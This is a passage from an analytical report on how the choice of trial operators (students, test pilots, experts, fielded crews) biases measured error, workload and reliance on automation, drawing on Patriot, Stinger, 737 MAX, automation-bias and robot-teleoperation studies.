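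Rauffet chose similar people "for reasons of homogeneity". This makes sense in a laboratory, where less variation between people makes it easier to detect the effect of a harder task. But a trial meant to describe fielded crews has to measure that variation, and Rauffet's recruitment removed much of it.

Physiological sensors have the same problem. In an experiment with 17 people on the same simulator, Rauffet trained software to sort mental effort into three levels from pupil and heart data. The best method was right 78% of the time on average when trained on the same person's data, but only 61% when trained on other people's.

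Gaming experience could matter a great deal in these tasks, which involve clicking quickly on many moving icons. Many young soldiers also play video games, though, so it may distort the results less than it first appears to. Testers could compare the two groups by asking fielded crews the same question about weekly gaming hours.

### Why testers use surrogates

Some reasons for using surrogates are very good, and safety is the strongest. When untried software controls a fighter close to another aircraft, the person on board has to recognise a dangerous manoeuvre early and recover from it. Test pilots train for this, and it would be reckless to use an average squadron pilot just to make the sample representative. The argument applies much less to simulators, where an ordinary pilot can make a mistake without harm.

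An unfinished prototype is another reason to use engineers instead of ordinary crews. One fix would have improved the DASH 2 tool by more than 20 percentage points, so a careful estimate of how often ordinary crews accepted its wrong recommendations would have been out of date as soon as a programmer changed the algorithm. At that stage, finding the faults is more useful than measuring their consequences in a population, and four willing engineers may find them faster than 40 crews.

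Crews are also scarce. Few commanders would release 60 reconnaissance operators for a study, and a small representative group can be less informative than a large unrepresentative one. When testers compare two groups of n people each, the standard error of the difference (its typical random error) is the spread between people multiplied by √(2/n). With 20 people per group, as in the study by Bowers and colleagues, that is about 0.32 of the spread. With three per group it is 0.82, so only a very large effect would be detectable. A tester who can get only six real operators might reasonably use students to choose between two displays, then test the chosen display with the operators.

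That plan works only if the display that is better for students is also better for operators. Feitelson (2015), in *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research*, defends this assumption for a civilian field in which 87% of the experiments reported between 1993 and 2002 used students. Most such experiments compare one tool or method with another, so only the relative result has to carry over, even if professionals make far fewer errors overall. Feitelson considers students reasonable participants when the task needs only basic skills and the tools are quick to learn. He also considers the label "student" a crude measure of ability, since the abilities of students and professionals overlap widely.

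In some of the experiments that Feitelson reviews, however, the relative result changed with experience. In one, extra notes on diagrams of web applications helped inexperienced students more than experienced participants, who could largely follow the diagrams without them. In another, diagrams of a system's behaviour helped experienced users but had no significant effect for inexperienced ones. Statisticians call this kind of difference between groups effect modification. A trial with novices alone would have overrated the notes for experienced users and missed the value of the behaviour diagrams. The argument from relative results is therefore sound for a simple display that anyone can learn in minutes, but weak for an aid whose value depends on knowing the job.

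Expert surrogates may also give better fault reports. Test pilots learn to describe precisely what an aircraft did and under what conditions, whereas an ordinary operator may only know that something felt wrong. The battle managers at DASH 2 could explain to programmers why a recommendation made no tactical sense, which a student could not have done. Feitelson similarly notes that surveys of professional programmers uncovered problems that students would rarely meet. But Meister's warning that skilled people compensate for weak points still applies. The best group for finding faults is probably a mixture of experts, who can judge the machine's reasoning, and less practised people, who are more likely to have trouble with its menus.

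One argument is that prior skill matters less when a system is new to everyone. Rauffet could not recruit expert swarm operators because the system was experimental, and reasoned that young men with scientific training and gaming skills could represent future drone operators. Long experience with older equipment might even be a disadvantage. Bowers and colleagues found a weak trend of this kind among participants who had received an introduction to the AI. Those with previous AI experience scored 1.45 on a three-question quiz about its behaviour, against 2.11 for those without, perhaps because they brought assumptions that didn't apply to this system.

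But a new system makes people equal only in their lack of experience with it. A swarm commander in a town still has to decide which building to search first and what to do about a suspected bomb, and an infantry sergeant knows things about both that a science student does not. Aptitude and motivation also vary as much as ever. The argument that everyone is new to the system gets weaker with time, since within a few years the service will have experienced swarm operators and will want to know how they perform.

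Judging whether participants are representative also requires a guess about who will get the job. Rauffet's 22 men were a fair choice if an army fills its swarm posts with young gamers from technical courses, but not if it gives the controls to whoever is free in the platoon.

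## How much do error and workload depend on the operator?

The choice of operators biases a trial only as far as operators differ. Some of the best figures on how much they differ come from the US Army in the 1980s and early 1990s, when it wanted to know the value of recruiting more capable people. The usual measure of aptitude is the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which recruits take on entering the US military. The services convert scores to percentiles and group them into categories. Categories I, II and IIIA make up the top half, IIIB runs from about the 30th to the 50th percentile, and IV from the 10th to the 30th.

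### Patriot operators in simulated battles

Patriot is an air defence missile system whose operators sit at consoles and decide which aircraft to engage. *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System* (Orvis, Childress and Polich, 1992), a RAND study, examined how far operators' results depended on their AFQT scores. The study had 218 soldiers from Patriot units and 97 students on the Army's training course for the job fight simulated air battles on the Army's Patriot trainer. There were four scenarios: defending a point, defending an area, a mixture of the two, and a battalion-level battle.

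A later review from RAND, *Determinants of Productivity for Military Personnel* (2005), reproduces the predicted results for an operator in each category.

| Predicted result | I | II | IIIA | IIIB | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft destroyed, of 78 | 53 | 51 | 48 | 45 | 42 |
| Hits on defended assets, of 28 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Missiles used for 10 tactically correct kills | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
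| Mixed-defence score, of 100 | 65 | 57 | 46 | 39 | 30 |
| Battlefield survival score, of 100 | 68 | 58 | 46 | 37 | 26 |

The simulator recorded the soldiers' performance directly, but the figures for each category are predictions from a statistical model fitted to all 315 soldiers. The model predicts that an operator in category IV will destroy 21% fewer aircraft than one in category I and let through 36 instead of 25.

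The figures in the last two rows are almost certainly percentile ranks among the operators. RAND's review labels them probabilities of success, which makes the effect look much bigger than in the other rows. In the mixed defence, each AFQT percentile point corresponded to 0.012 standard deviations. The midpoints of categories I and IV are about 76 points apart, which makes a difference of 0.91 standard deviations. An operator who drops by that much from the 65th percentile lands at the 30th, exactly as in the table. So a survival score of 26 would mean that the operator did better than about a quarter of the others, not that the operator survived a quarter of the battles.

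The best-known finding is that moving up one AFQT category improved performance at least as much as a year of experience as an operator, or frequent training. The regression results allow a rough check of the comparison with experience, since one category is about 20 percentile points and the model counts experience in months. For protecting assets in the mixed defence, one category was worth about 0.24 standard deviations and a year of experience about 0.20. The gap was wider in the area defence, at 0.18 against 0.07. In the battalion battle, experience had the larger estimate, 0.10 against 0.06, but neither was distinguishable from zero. Aptitude had no measurable effect on how efficiently soldiers used missiles in that battle, but it did affect their tactical kills.

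The comparison between students and unit members has had less attention, but it bears more directly on the use of surrogate operators. The model held aptitude, time as an operator and simulator practice constant. The two groups did not differ reliably in protecting assets in any scenario. Unit members scored between 0.26 and 0.58 standard deviations higher on tactical kills and 0.40 higher on battlefield survival, differences equivalent to as much as one and a half AFQT categories. A tester who used students would therefore have estimated damage to assets roughly correctly but underestimated kills.

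Aptitude also leaves most of the variation unexplained. If AFQT scores in the sample had a standard deviation of 20 points, they would account for about 6% of the variation in the mixed-defence results. The rest comes from chance, experience, motivation and other factors the test does not measure. A trial crew could therefore match fielded crews exactly on AFQT and still perform much better or worse.

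### A missile that needed better gunners

The Stinger is a small anti-aircraft missile that one person fires from the shoulder. Nelson, Schmitz and Promisel, of the US Army Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences, studied it in *The Impact of Personnel Quality on STINGER Weapon System Performance* (1984). They worked backwards from its field tests to ask whether the Army could have predicted, while designing the missile, what kind of gunner it would need.

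Their model multiplies the effectiveness of the equipment by the probability that the gunner carries out every step of the firing sequence correctly, from detecting the aircraft to engaging it within range. The real requirement was classified, but in their illustration the equipment's effectiveness is 0.60 and the whole system has to reach 0.50, so the gunner must succeed at least 83% of the time.

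The gunners' success rates came from two tests, one on flat terrain in the United States in good visibility and one in the mountains of West Germany in poor visibility. Nelson and colleagues split the results into scenarios by conditions such as the type of aircraft, its flight path and whether the gunner had early warning. They had enough data for 27 scenarios.

Neither test recorded the gunners' AFQT categories. The analysts assumed that all of them were in categories I to IIIA because they had been selected beforehand for their ability at the firing tasks. To estimate how other soldiers would do, the analysts turned to the Redeye, an older missile with nearly the same firing steps, for which the Army had results by category. They then scaled the Stinger results down in the same proportions.

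The median drop was 13% for category IIIB and 18% for category IV. The test gunners reached the required level in 14 of the 27 scenarios, or 52% (the document's summary gives 47%). Soldiers in categories IIIB and IV, who made up 78% of the Army's Stinger gunners, would not reach it in any scenario.

The bias from a golden crew can be roughly estimated from these figures. Using the median drops, the average gunner in service would succeed 10% to 14% less often than the gunners in the tests, depending on how the 78% is split between the two lower categories. If the test gunners succeeded 80% of the time, the Army should have expected about 70% from gunners in service.

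Only the test gunners' success rates and the Redeye results were measured; the figures for lower-scoring Stinger gunners are inferred. If some of the test gunners came from the lower categories, the estimates for lower-scoring gunners are too low, because the scaling adjusts for a weakness that the test results already include. The estimates for everyone else are too high if the test gunners were exceptional even for the top half.

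Part of the problem was the specification in the Stinger's development plan, which required that "a skilled operator" could complete the mechanical steps within a set time. A weapon can meet that requirement and still be too hard for most of the people who will carry it. Nelson and colleagues considered simplifying the weapon, training soldiers more, or recruiting better ones. They put the cost of recruiting a high-scoring soldier at about $10,000 and the cost of a missile at $50,000. With a 13% difference in hits, the better recruit repays the recruiting cost by the second shot.

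Barber (1990), in *Short Range Air Defense (SHORAD) Engagement Performance Criteria Development and Validation*, reports six later experiments in which soldiers of known experience used the Stinger and two other short-range weapons, Chaparral and Vulcan, against scaled-down targets on a desert range. Performance varied with experience, scenario difficulty and individual ability. Earlier work in the same programme had ranked experience as the most important individual difference, followed by eyesight and visual perception, then cognitive and motor skills. For Patriot, aptitude had the most consistent effect. This difference makes some sense, because a Stinger gunner has to find a distant aircraft in the sky while a Patriot operator works from a screen. Testers therefore can't assume that the trait to match for one air defence weapon is the right one for another.

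### Other jobs and newer machines

The studies that RAND reviewed in 2005 mostly show that aptitude, training and experience each improve performance, but the size of the effect varies greatly by job.

Success clearly depended on the operators when teams of three soldiers had to get a communications system working. Among teams from active units with average scores in the middle of category IIIA, the model predicted that 63% would succeed in the time allowed. For teams one category lower, it predicted 47%. The corresponding figures for teams fresh from the training course were 40% and 25%. A team of recent graduates therefore needed average scores about one category higher to do as well as a team from an active unit. Each additional high-scoring member raised the chance of success by about 8 percentage points, so a team would be unrepresentatively good if all three members were high scorers,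 but not if only one was.

In a tank gunnery exercise, results were 34% better when the gunner scored in category IIIA rather than category IV, and about 20% better when the commander did. The coefficients in the review that reports these figures imply somewhat smaller gains, nearer 25% and 18%. The differences were much smaller among Air Force maintenance staff. In four specialties, high scorers beat low scorers on hands-on tests by 1.5 to 5.1 points, while the spread between individuals was about 10 points.

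Practice also affects error, which matters for trials that use veteran pilots. In cargo drops from C-130 transports, the predicted miss distance fell from 117 yards for a copilot with 500 career flying hours to 85 yards for one with 3,000.

RAND's review also warns that these studies largely describe the military of the 1980s, and that the evidence on how productive people are at different stages of a career is dated. A more recent paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, *Understanding and Managing Military Personnel Quality* (Horowitz, Roberts and Pechacek, 2019), casts more doubt on the aptitude findings themselves, calling the evidence on AFQT and task performance inconsistent. For example, some studies of maintenance crews find that higher scores predict readier ships or aircraft, and others do not.

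Much of the inconsistency has been attributed to selection. If the Army accepts gunners who have either a high aptitude score or unusually steady hands, then the accepted gunners with low scores will tend to have steady hands. Comparing high and low scorers in that group therefore makes aptitude look less useful than it is. None of the studies assigned aptitude at random, so the claim that aptitude *caused* the difference in performance remains an inference, even where the researchers measured performance precisely.

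This is less of a problem for testers than for recruiters, who need to know what would happen if the Army took in different people. Testers need only a description of how the people in the trial differ from those in the units, whatever the reason for the difference.

Years of service are no more reliable a guide to performance. At the Army's National Training Center, higher AFQT scores predicted better performance among inexperienced soldiers but not among those with at least 20 months of experience. In the Navy, graduates of a 16-week course with a computer tutor repaired information systems considerably better than specialists who averaged 9.2 years in the fleet. A trial crew chosen for long service might therefore perform worse than a well-trained new one.

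The important question for AI-enabled systems is whether automation makes operators perform more alike, and the tank research is weak evidence that it can. According to Horowitz and colleagues, commanders and gunners with higher aptitude scores did much better on the older M-60 tank, but high and low scorers performed almost equally well on the newer M-1. The M-1's more intuitive technology probably reduced the mental effort of gunnery, which helps low scorers most. Horowitz and colleagues consider it premature to conclude that aptitude stopped mattering, since the selection problem could produce the same pattern. The M-1 also dates from the 1980s, so the finding may not carry over to AI-enabled systems.

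A newer laboratory study, *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah, 2020), supports the same conclusion. It recruited 12 people with experience of controlling robots remotely. Six had a background in bomb disposal, three of them as professional technicians, and were used to driving simple robot arms with switches and joysticks. The other six had operated MIT's humanoid robot in a DARPA robotics competition, through the same computer interface used in the study.

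Each person used a two-armed robot in another room to move a cylinder, pull a cylinder out of a box, and open a cabinet and press a button inside it. They controlled the robot in four ways. In two, one with a three-dimensional view and one without, they moved a small replica of the robot's arms and the robot copied the movements. In the third, they placed virtual hands on a screen and the software worked out the movement. In the fourth, the software also suggested each movement, and the operator approved or rejected it.

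With the virtual hands alone, the bomb-disposal group took an estimated 1.72 times as long as the competition group. When the software suggested the movements, the groups no longer differed significantly in time, which Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues call a performance equaliser. With six people in each group, however, a fairly large difference could still be non-significant. The software had also already learned these exact tasks, so nobody had to cope with a bad plan for an unfamiliar task. The equalising effect was also limited to time, because across all four methods the bomb-disposal group repeated more grasps and knocked the target object out of place more often.

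If automation makes operators more alike in routine work, surrogates and fielded crews would perform similarly in a trial made up of routine runs. Differences might then appear mainly when the automation fails and the operator has to work out what went wrong.

### Test pilots and the Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of that kind comes from civil aviation. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of these aircraft crashed after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, killing everyone on board.

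Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to stop such a failure in time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, gave guidance that pilots would need one second to recognise an emergency and three more to react, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How a Dumbed Down Calculation Helped Boeing Certify 737 Max Jet*. A joint review of the certification found no studies that supported those times, and the same article cites a NASA study of airline pilots whose results conflicted with them. The four-second assumption followed accepted FAA standards, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, so the weakness was in the regulator's guidance and not in a lenient rule Boeing had invented for its own aircraft.

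Aerospace America reports that Boeing's own test pilots practised overriding a false activation of MCAS in simulator sessions in 2016. They knew what kind of failure was coming, and the tests did not reproduce all the alerts that would accompany it. The assessment also considered a stabiliser that moved at 0.20 degrees per second, while MCAS moved it at 0.27. Over four seconds, MCAS would move the stabiliser 1.1 degrees, rather than the 0.8 degrees considered in the assessment.

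The crews in the accidents pulled back on their control columns and used the electric switches to raise the nose, but the software kept pushing it down. The Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the stabiliser motors, as they were supposed to, but by then the forces on the tail made the manual wheel hard to turn, so they switched the motors back on. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as concluding that the pilots' responses "were not consistent with the underlying assumptions" in the hazard assessments.

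The accidents don't provide a measure of the gap between test pilots and airline pilots, because the two groups differed not only in skill but also in what they expected, how many alarms were sounding and how fast the stabiliser moved. The chairman of the NTSB emphasised the "multiple alarms and alerts at the same time". A test pilot taken by surprise in the same cockpit might also have taken far longer than four seconds to respond. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* suggests this, since it describes a ten-second "catastrophic" MCAS test scenario involving Boeing's own test pilot.

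One Mile at Time's *Boeing Tried To “Coach” FAA Pilots On 737 MAX* recounts the only direct comparison, which a whistleblower alleged took place in a later simulator exercise with two FAA pilots. The test pilot from the certification office reportedly reacted in about four seconds and a pilot from the group that evaluates crew training in about sixteen, although Boeing officials had reminded them beforehand which switch to use. A fourfold difference would be enormous if it held across pilots in general, but two people can't establish that. Because of the coaching, even the slower time is a poor guide to how quickly a crew taken by surprise would react.

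The NTSB's 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* made seven recommendations to the FAA. One was that, before the MAX returned to service, assessments of the aircraft should consider how all possible alerts and indications would affect pilots' recognition and response. This recommendation concerns test conditions more than the choice of pilots. Newser's *Pilots in Safety Tests Are Too Skilled, Investigation Finds* quotes a senior investigator who wanted assumptions based on "what the average pilot would do" instead of on test pilots, who know the aircraft extremely well.

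The average pilot is a better basis for a safety limit than a test pilot, but still a weak one. If a design leaves just enough time for a pilot of average speed, roughly half of all pilots will be too slow. Assessors need to know how long the slowest few per cent take, and they can't learn that from a handful of pilots, however typical.

The standard changed for the redesigned MAX. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes a review intended to show that line pilots (ordinary airline pilots) could reasonably manage the redesign's failures. The board also examined the proposed training and used Boeing's engineering simulator for its evaluations. The safety claim is therefore about line pilots, but specifying that population does not by itself determine how many of them must take part in the tests or how to choose them.

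Changes for other aircraft came more slowly. In May 2023 GAMA was still sorting through the human-factors recommendations that had followed the accidents, and it described its *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) as a way to open a discussion with the certification authorities. GAMA's later guidance on choosing pilots favors operational pilots for certification tests, which is at least consistent with the lesson of the MAX.

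### Why skilled operators may report less workload

Skill should affect workload by changing spare capacity, the attention a person has left while doing a task. Practice makes parts of a task automatic, so the task takes up less of an expert's attention.

Suppose that checking vehicle labels takes 40% of an expert's capacity and 80% of a novice's. Both can do the job, and their error rates may be the same, but the expert will probably rate it as easier. If a radio conversation needs another 30%, the expert is at 70% and can do both, while the novice would need 110% and has to leave something undone. Workload measured in a trial with experts would therefore be too low for an ordinary crew, and the trial could also miss errors that appear only when such a crew runs out of capacity. A trial with novices on an easy task might miss those errors too.

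Lower workload ratings can have causes other than spare capacity. People rate a task against others they remember, so someone who has defused a bomb may find little in a laboratory stressful. Experts can also use their spare attention to do more, such as checking labels that a novice would accept without question. They could then have as high a workload as the novice but get better results.

The robot study shows that workload ratings can follow performance only loosely. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues gave both groups the NASA Task Load Index. The bomb-disposal group reported less frustration with all four methods and rated their own performance more favourably, even though they repeated more grasps and displaced more objects. Their training for dangerous work under time pressure seems a likelier explanation than spare capacity, which should have reduced these errors. They were also older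 on average, at 34 against 27 or 28. No novices took part, so the study compares two kinds of expertise and can't show how much workload falls as people gain skill.

Its results on overall workload are more useful for choosing between designs. Both groups rated the suggested movements as the least demanding method, but their rankings diverged without the suggestions. The competition group rated the virtual hands as less demanding than either version of the replica arms, while the bomb-disposal group rated the virtual hands as the most demanding method. This is another case of effect modification, because the interface's effect on workload differed between the groups. Some of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty, but a team that tested only the competition group could have chosen an interface that bomb-disposal technicians find more demanding than the alternative.

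Xu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Intuitive interaction flow*, looked for physiological differences between expert and novice excavator operators. They recorded brain and muscle signals from ten operators with more than five years of experience and ten with one to six months. The operators dug a trench and then searched for a buried steel pipe without touching it. The researchers expected the experts to show lower mental load and closer coordination between brain and muscle, and they report distinct physiological patterns for intuitive and deliberate ways of working.

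Those patterns are weak evidence about spare capacity. Vibration and noise spoiled so much of the data that only seven people in each group remained. The machine's vibration also overlapped with theta waves, one of the brain rhythms that researchers most often link to workload, so the team had to leave them out. The team measured a difference in the remaining signals and inferred a difference in effort from it. Researchers could measure spare capacity more directly by giving experts and novices the same second task, such as responding to a tone, and comparing how many tones they miss. The swarm trial at Fort Campbell had no newcomers to compare with its two commanders, so it can't show how much of their low workload came from the interface and how much from their familiarity with it.

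## Do experts and ordinary crews rely on machines differently?

Several experiments suggest that skilled people rely on machines less than ordinary crews do, in which case a trial with experts would understate over-reliance and overstate under-reliance. But there are exceptions, so testers can't always predict even the direction of the bias. It seems to depend on what the person is an expert in, how good the machine is, and how long the person has used it.

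### Professionals who discounted good advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Everyone estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph and made forecasts about Tesla's car deliveries in 2016, Western sanctions in response to a cyber attack, and the date on which the United Kingdom would formally start to leave the European Union. After each answer, participants saw advice and could revise it. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, but the number was the same either way.

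The measure was weight of advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully adopted). The lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the roughly 30% typical in such experiments. The gap between the two groups was about 0.6 standard deviations.

The professionals forecast less accurately than the lay people when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm, because they made less use of it. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice supposedly came from people.

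How discounting advice affects accuracy depends on how good the advice is. Suppose someone first guesses that the stranger weighs 140 pounds, the advice is 163, and the true weight is 164. A person who gives the advice a weight of 0.5 ends at 151.5, while one who gives it 0.2 ends at 144.6, further from the truth. On the cyber question, the advice was a 12% chance of sanctions, and the sanctions came on December 29, 2016, so anyone who started with a higher figure and ignored the advice did better. A trial with these professionals would therefore make a good aid look less useful, and a bad aid look safer, than a trial with people who listen to the advice.

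The professionals may have ignored advice more because they were generally confident in their own judgement than because they had special knowledge. Two of the four tasks, the stranger's weight and Tesla's deliveries, had little to do with national security. This explanation fits the evidence in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which assessed about 2,000 national security officials and found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". Logg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which practising attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did.

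However, the two groups differed in more than expertise. The professionals were older on average (46 against 39), and 67 of the 70 were men. They were competing for an iPad, while the lay people were competing for $10. Not all of the professionals forecast regularly. On a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), they averaged 3.7 for how often they made forecasts at work, against 2.3 for the lay people. Nobody in either group learned during the experiment whether the advice had been right. An operator who sees an aid get fifty labels right in a shift may come to treat it differently.

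### Knowing about AI and knowing the task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether knowledge of AI affects reliance. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

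People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with a 25% chance of doing so. The chance was 20% for people with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience of AI, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

If the curve holds for military crews, AI engineers would switch less often than crews who have picked up a little about AI from the news. Recruiting people with no background in AI could also mislead testers, since those recruits too would switch less often than the crews. But the differences are modest, and the upper end of the curve is uncertain because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

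Switching is also a poor measure of over-reliance here. The researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right or wrong, so the aid was right only about half the time, no better than chance. Low switching was sensible with that aid but would be under-reliance with one that was right 95% of the time.

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently, but a later experiment gives some reason to expect a difference. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

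The cadets switched after 14% of recommendations and the public after 23%. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having had "extensive testing and training" as when they were told that testing was still under way. The description made almost no difference to how often the matched public switched. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education and lessons on AI may be the reason.

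Calibration is a plausible explanation, but the cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, and people who can do a task need less advice. The cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. In the earlier survey, each additional correct practice answer went with a drop of about 0.8 percentage points in switching. The cadets averaged about 1.25 more correct answers out of five, so as a rough estimate, their skill would explain only 1 of the 9 percentage points between the groups. The true share is probably larger, since five quick pictures are a noisy test of skill.

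Knowledge of AI is a less convincing explanation than it first appears. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the index of AI background, against 0.25 for the public, and Kahn and colleagues take this to mean that the cadets were further along the curve towards good calibration. The raw averages from the earlier survey fit that interpretation, since switching peaked at an index of around 0.2. But the coefficients of Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model imply a peak at about 0.42, almost exactly the cadets' average. On that curve, the cadets should have switched more than the public. The comparison is approximate because the later study weighted the parts of the index slightly differently.

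The surveys were also three years apart. The public answered in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the pictures had not changed. Their argument is reasonable for the task itself, but less so for attitudes to an AI's recommendation.

The cadets and the public had almost the same average score for trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59), although they behaved very differently. This is a concern for anyone who measures reliance with a questionnaire.

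In a trial, civilian students may therefore accept more advice than military personnel would, and take less notice of what testers tell them about the aid's reliability. However, the cadets are also surrogates. They are future officers who spent a median of 12 minutes on an online survey, and a sergeant whose job is identifying aircraft might differ from them as much as they differ from the public. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that research on how serving personnel use AI remains limited.

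### Trained crews can over-rely too

Expertise does not necessarily protect people from over-relying on machines. In 2003, two accidents with the Patriot air defence system killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid, in units whose established practice was to default to the automated settings. The operators were trained soldiers using their own equipment.

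Trained crews have also made the opposite mistake. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Accidents show that both errors occur among trained crews, but not how often experts over-rely, since nobody counts the days on which a crew accepted a wrong output and nothing happened. They also suggest a gap in the experiments, whose participants had only a few minutes with an unfamiliar adviser, while the Patriot units had a long-standing routine of following the machine. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more over-reliance errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Fielded crews are most likely to have had months of consistent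 accuracy, so an expert who is sceptical in a short experiment may be much less so after a year in service.

Some evidence suggests that experts can distinguish well between machines of different quality. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, reports on research in which experienced fighter pilots distinguished reliable drones from unreliable ones, and one bad drone did not lower their trust in the rest. This is close to appropriate reliance, although pilots may not act in line with the trust they report.

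### Expert in what?

"Expert" can mean someone who knows the job, someone who knows the equipment, or someone who is quick with a keyboard. Two experiments suggest that these kinds of expertise have different effects on how much a machine helps.

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues asked 30 people aged 18 to 23 to build a house in the video game Minecraft with an AI partner. The partner gathered materials and made some of the parts, but only the human could build. Each person built the house with three versions of the partner. One gave no explanation, one showed a short phrase about what it was doing, and one showed the decision tree (a branching diagram of rules) it used to choose its actions.

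The researchers then looked at how fast the participants had built the house alone and found two clusters, which they called experts (17 people) and novices (13). The novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the decision tree, which was apparently too much to take in. The experts were slower with explanations than without, perhaps because they could already guess what a helpful partner would do and lost time reading about it.

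The study also varied how much participants were told about their partner. Some saw only the rules for its own actions, while others also saw how it inferred what the human was doing. Experts finished faster when they saw only the action rules, while novices showed no significant difference.

The groups were too small for the result to be reliable. Each participant saw only one level of information, so the 17 experts were split into two groups of perhaps eight and nine, and a couple of unusually fast builders in one group could have produced the result. The novice groups were even smaller, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers also decided how to separate experts from novices after seeing the data. Even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, so the study can't show how a true beginner would cope.

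Still, a difference like this could lead a programme to choose the wrong display, since slower players would do best with the short phrase and faster ones with no explanation. Participants' opinions would not have revealed the problem, because both groups rated the partner with the decision tree as more intelligent than the one that explained nothing. Because the partner was always cooperative, the study measures how much attending to explanations harms performance, and it has little bearing on whether experts would catch a machine's mistakes.

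*How Training and Experience Affect the Benefits of Autonomy* (Bruemmer, Nielsen and Gertman, 2008) distinguishes knowledge of the job from knowledge of the equipment. At the Idaho National Laboratory, 18 people drove a robot through an abandoned building to find two radioactive sources, as they might after a dirty bomb had exploded and scattered radioactive material. Seven were military bomb-disposal specialists who had used the same type of robot in the field and trained to respond to dirty bombs. Six, mostly from military civil support teams, had trained to respond to dirty bombs but had never used a robot. The other five were nuclear engineers who understood radiation but had no experience with robots or emergency response.

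Each person searched in three ways: with a joystick and video, with a joystick and a map that the robot drew as it moved, and by clicking on a destination and letting the robot find its own route. Hands-on training took less than 15 minutes. The researchers scored how accurately people marked the sources on a floor plan and counted scores of 18 to 20 as excellent.

| Group | Knew the job | Knew the robot | Result of letting the robot find its route |
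|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb-disposal specialists (7) | Yes | Yes | Share with excellent scores rose from 57% to 100% |
| Civil support teams (6) | Yes | No | Average score rose from 10.2 to 17.8 |
| Nuclear engineers (5) | No | No | Very little improvement |

The group that gained most knew the job but not the robot. With the joystick, they had to concentrate on driving. Once the robot drove itself, they could apply the search methods they had learned in training, and they did almost as well as the specialists. The engineers had no search method, and one of them tried to drive the robot out of the building to take readings from the outside.

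So if the Army had planned to give this robot to civil support teams, a trial with either of the other groups would have understated the benefit. The specialists had less room to improve, and the engineers couldn't use the freedom the automation gave them. A tester who divided operators only into "experts" and "novices" might have expected the engineers to gain the most, because they had the least experience.

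In the experiment, 11 of the 13 specialists and civil support staff preferred the automated mode, but only two of the five engineers did. The organisers had expected the opposite, that people with experience of driving robots would be less keen on automation, and an earlier study at the laboratory had found that expert drivers often resisted it. The engineers also reported significantly more workload, and twice as much frustration as the specialists.

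Automation made trained operators perform more alike, as it did with the robot arms that Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues studied. The standard deviation of their scores fell from more than 5 points to about 1.4. Part of that narrowing is probably an artefact, because scores near the maximum of 20 have little room to vary. The automation also worked well throughout. With five to seven people in a group, the results can indicate the direction of an effect but not reliably its size.

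### Test pilots, squadron pilots and the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) offers a rare chance to compare test pilots with operational pilots on nearly the same automation. When the system predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. It waits until about 1.5 seconds before a recovery would come too late, to avoid interrupting pilots who are flying low on purpose. The Air Force integrated it into the fleet in September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*.

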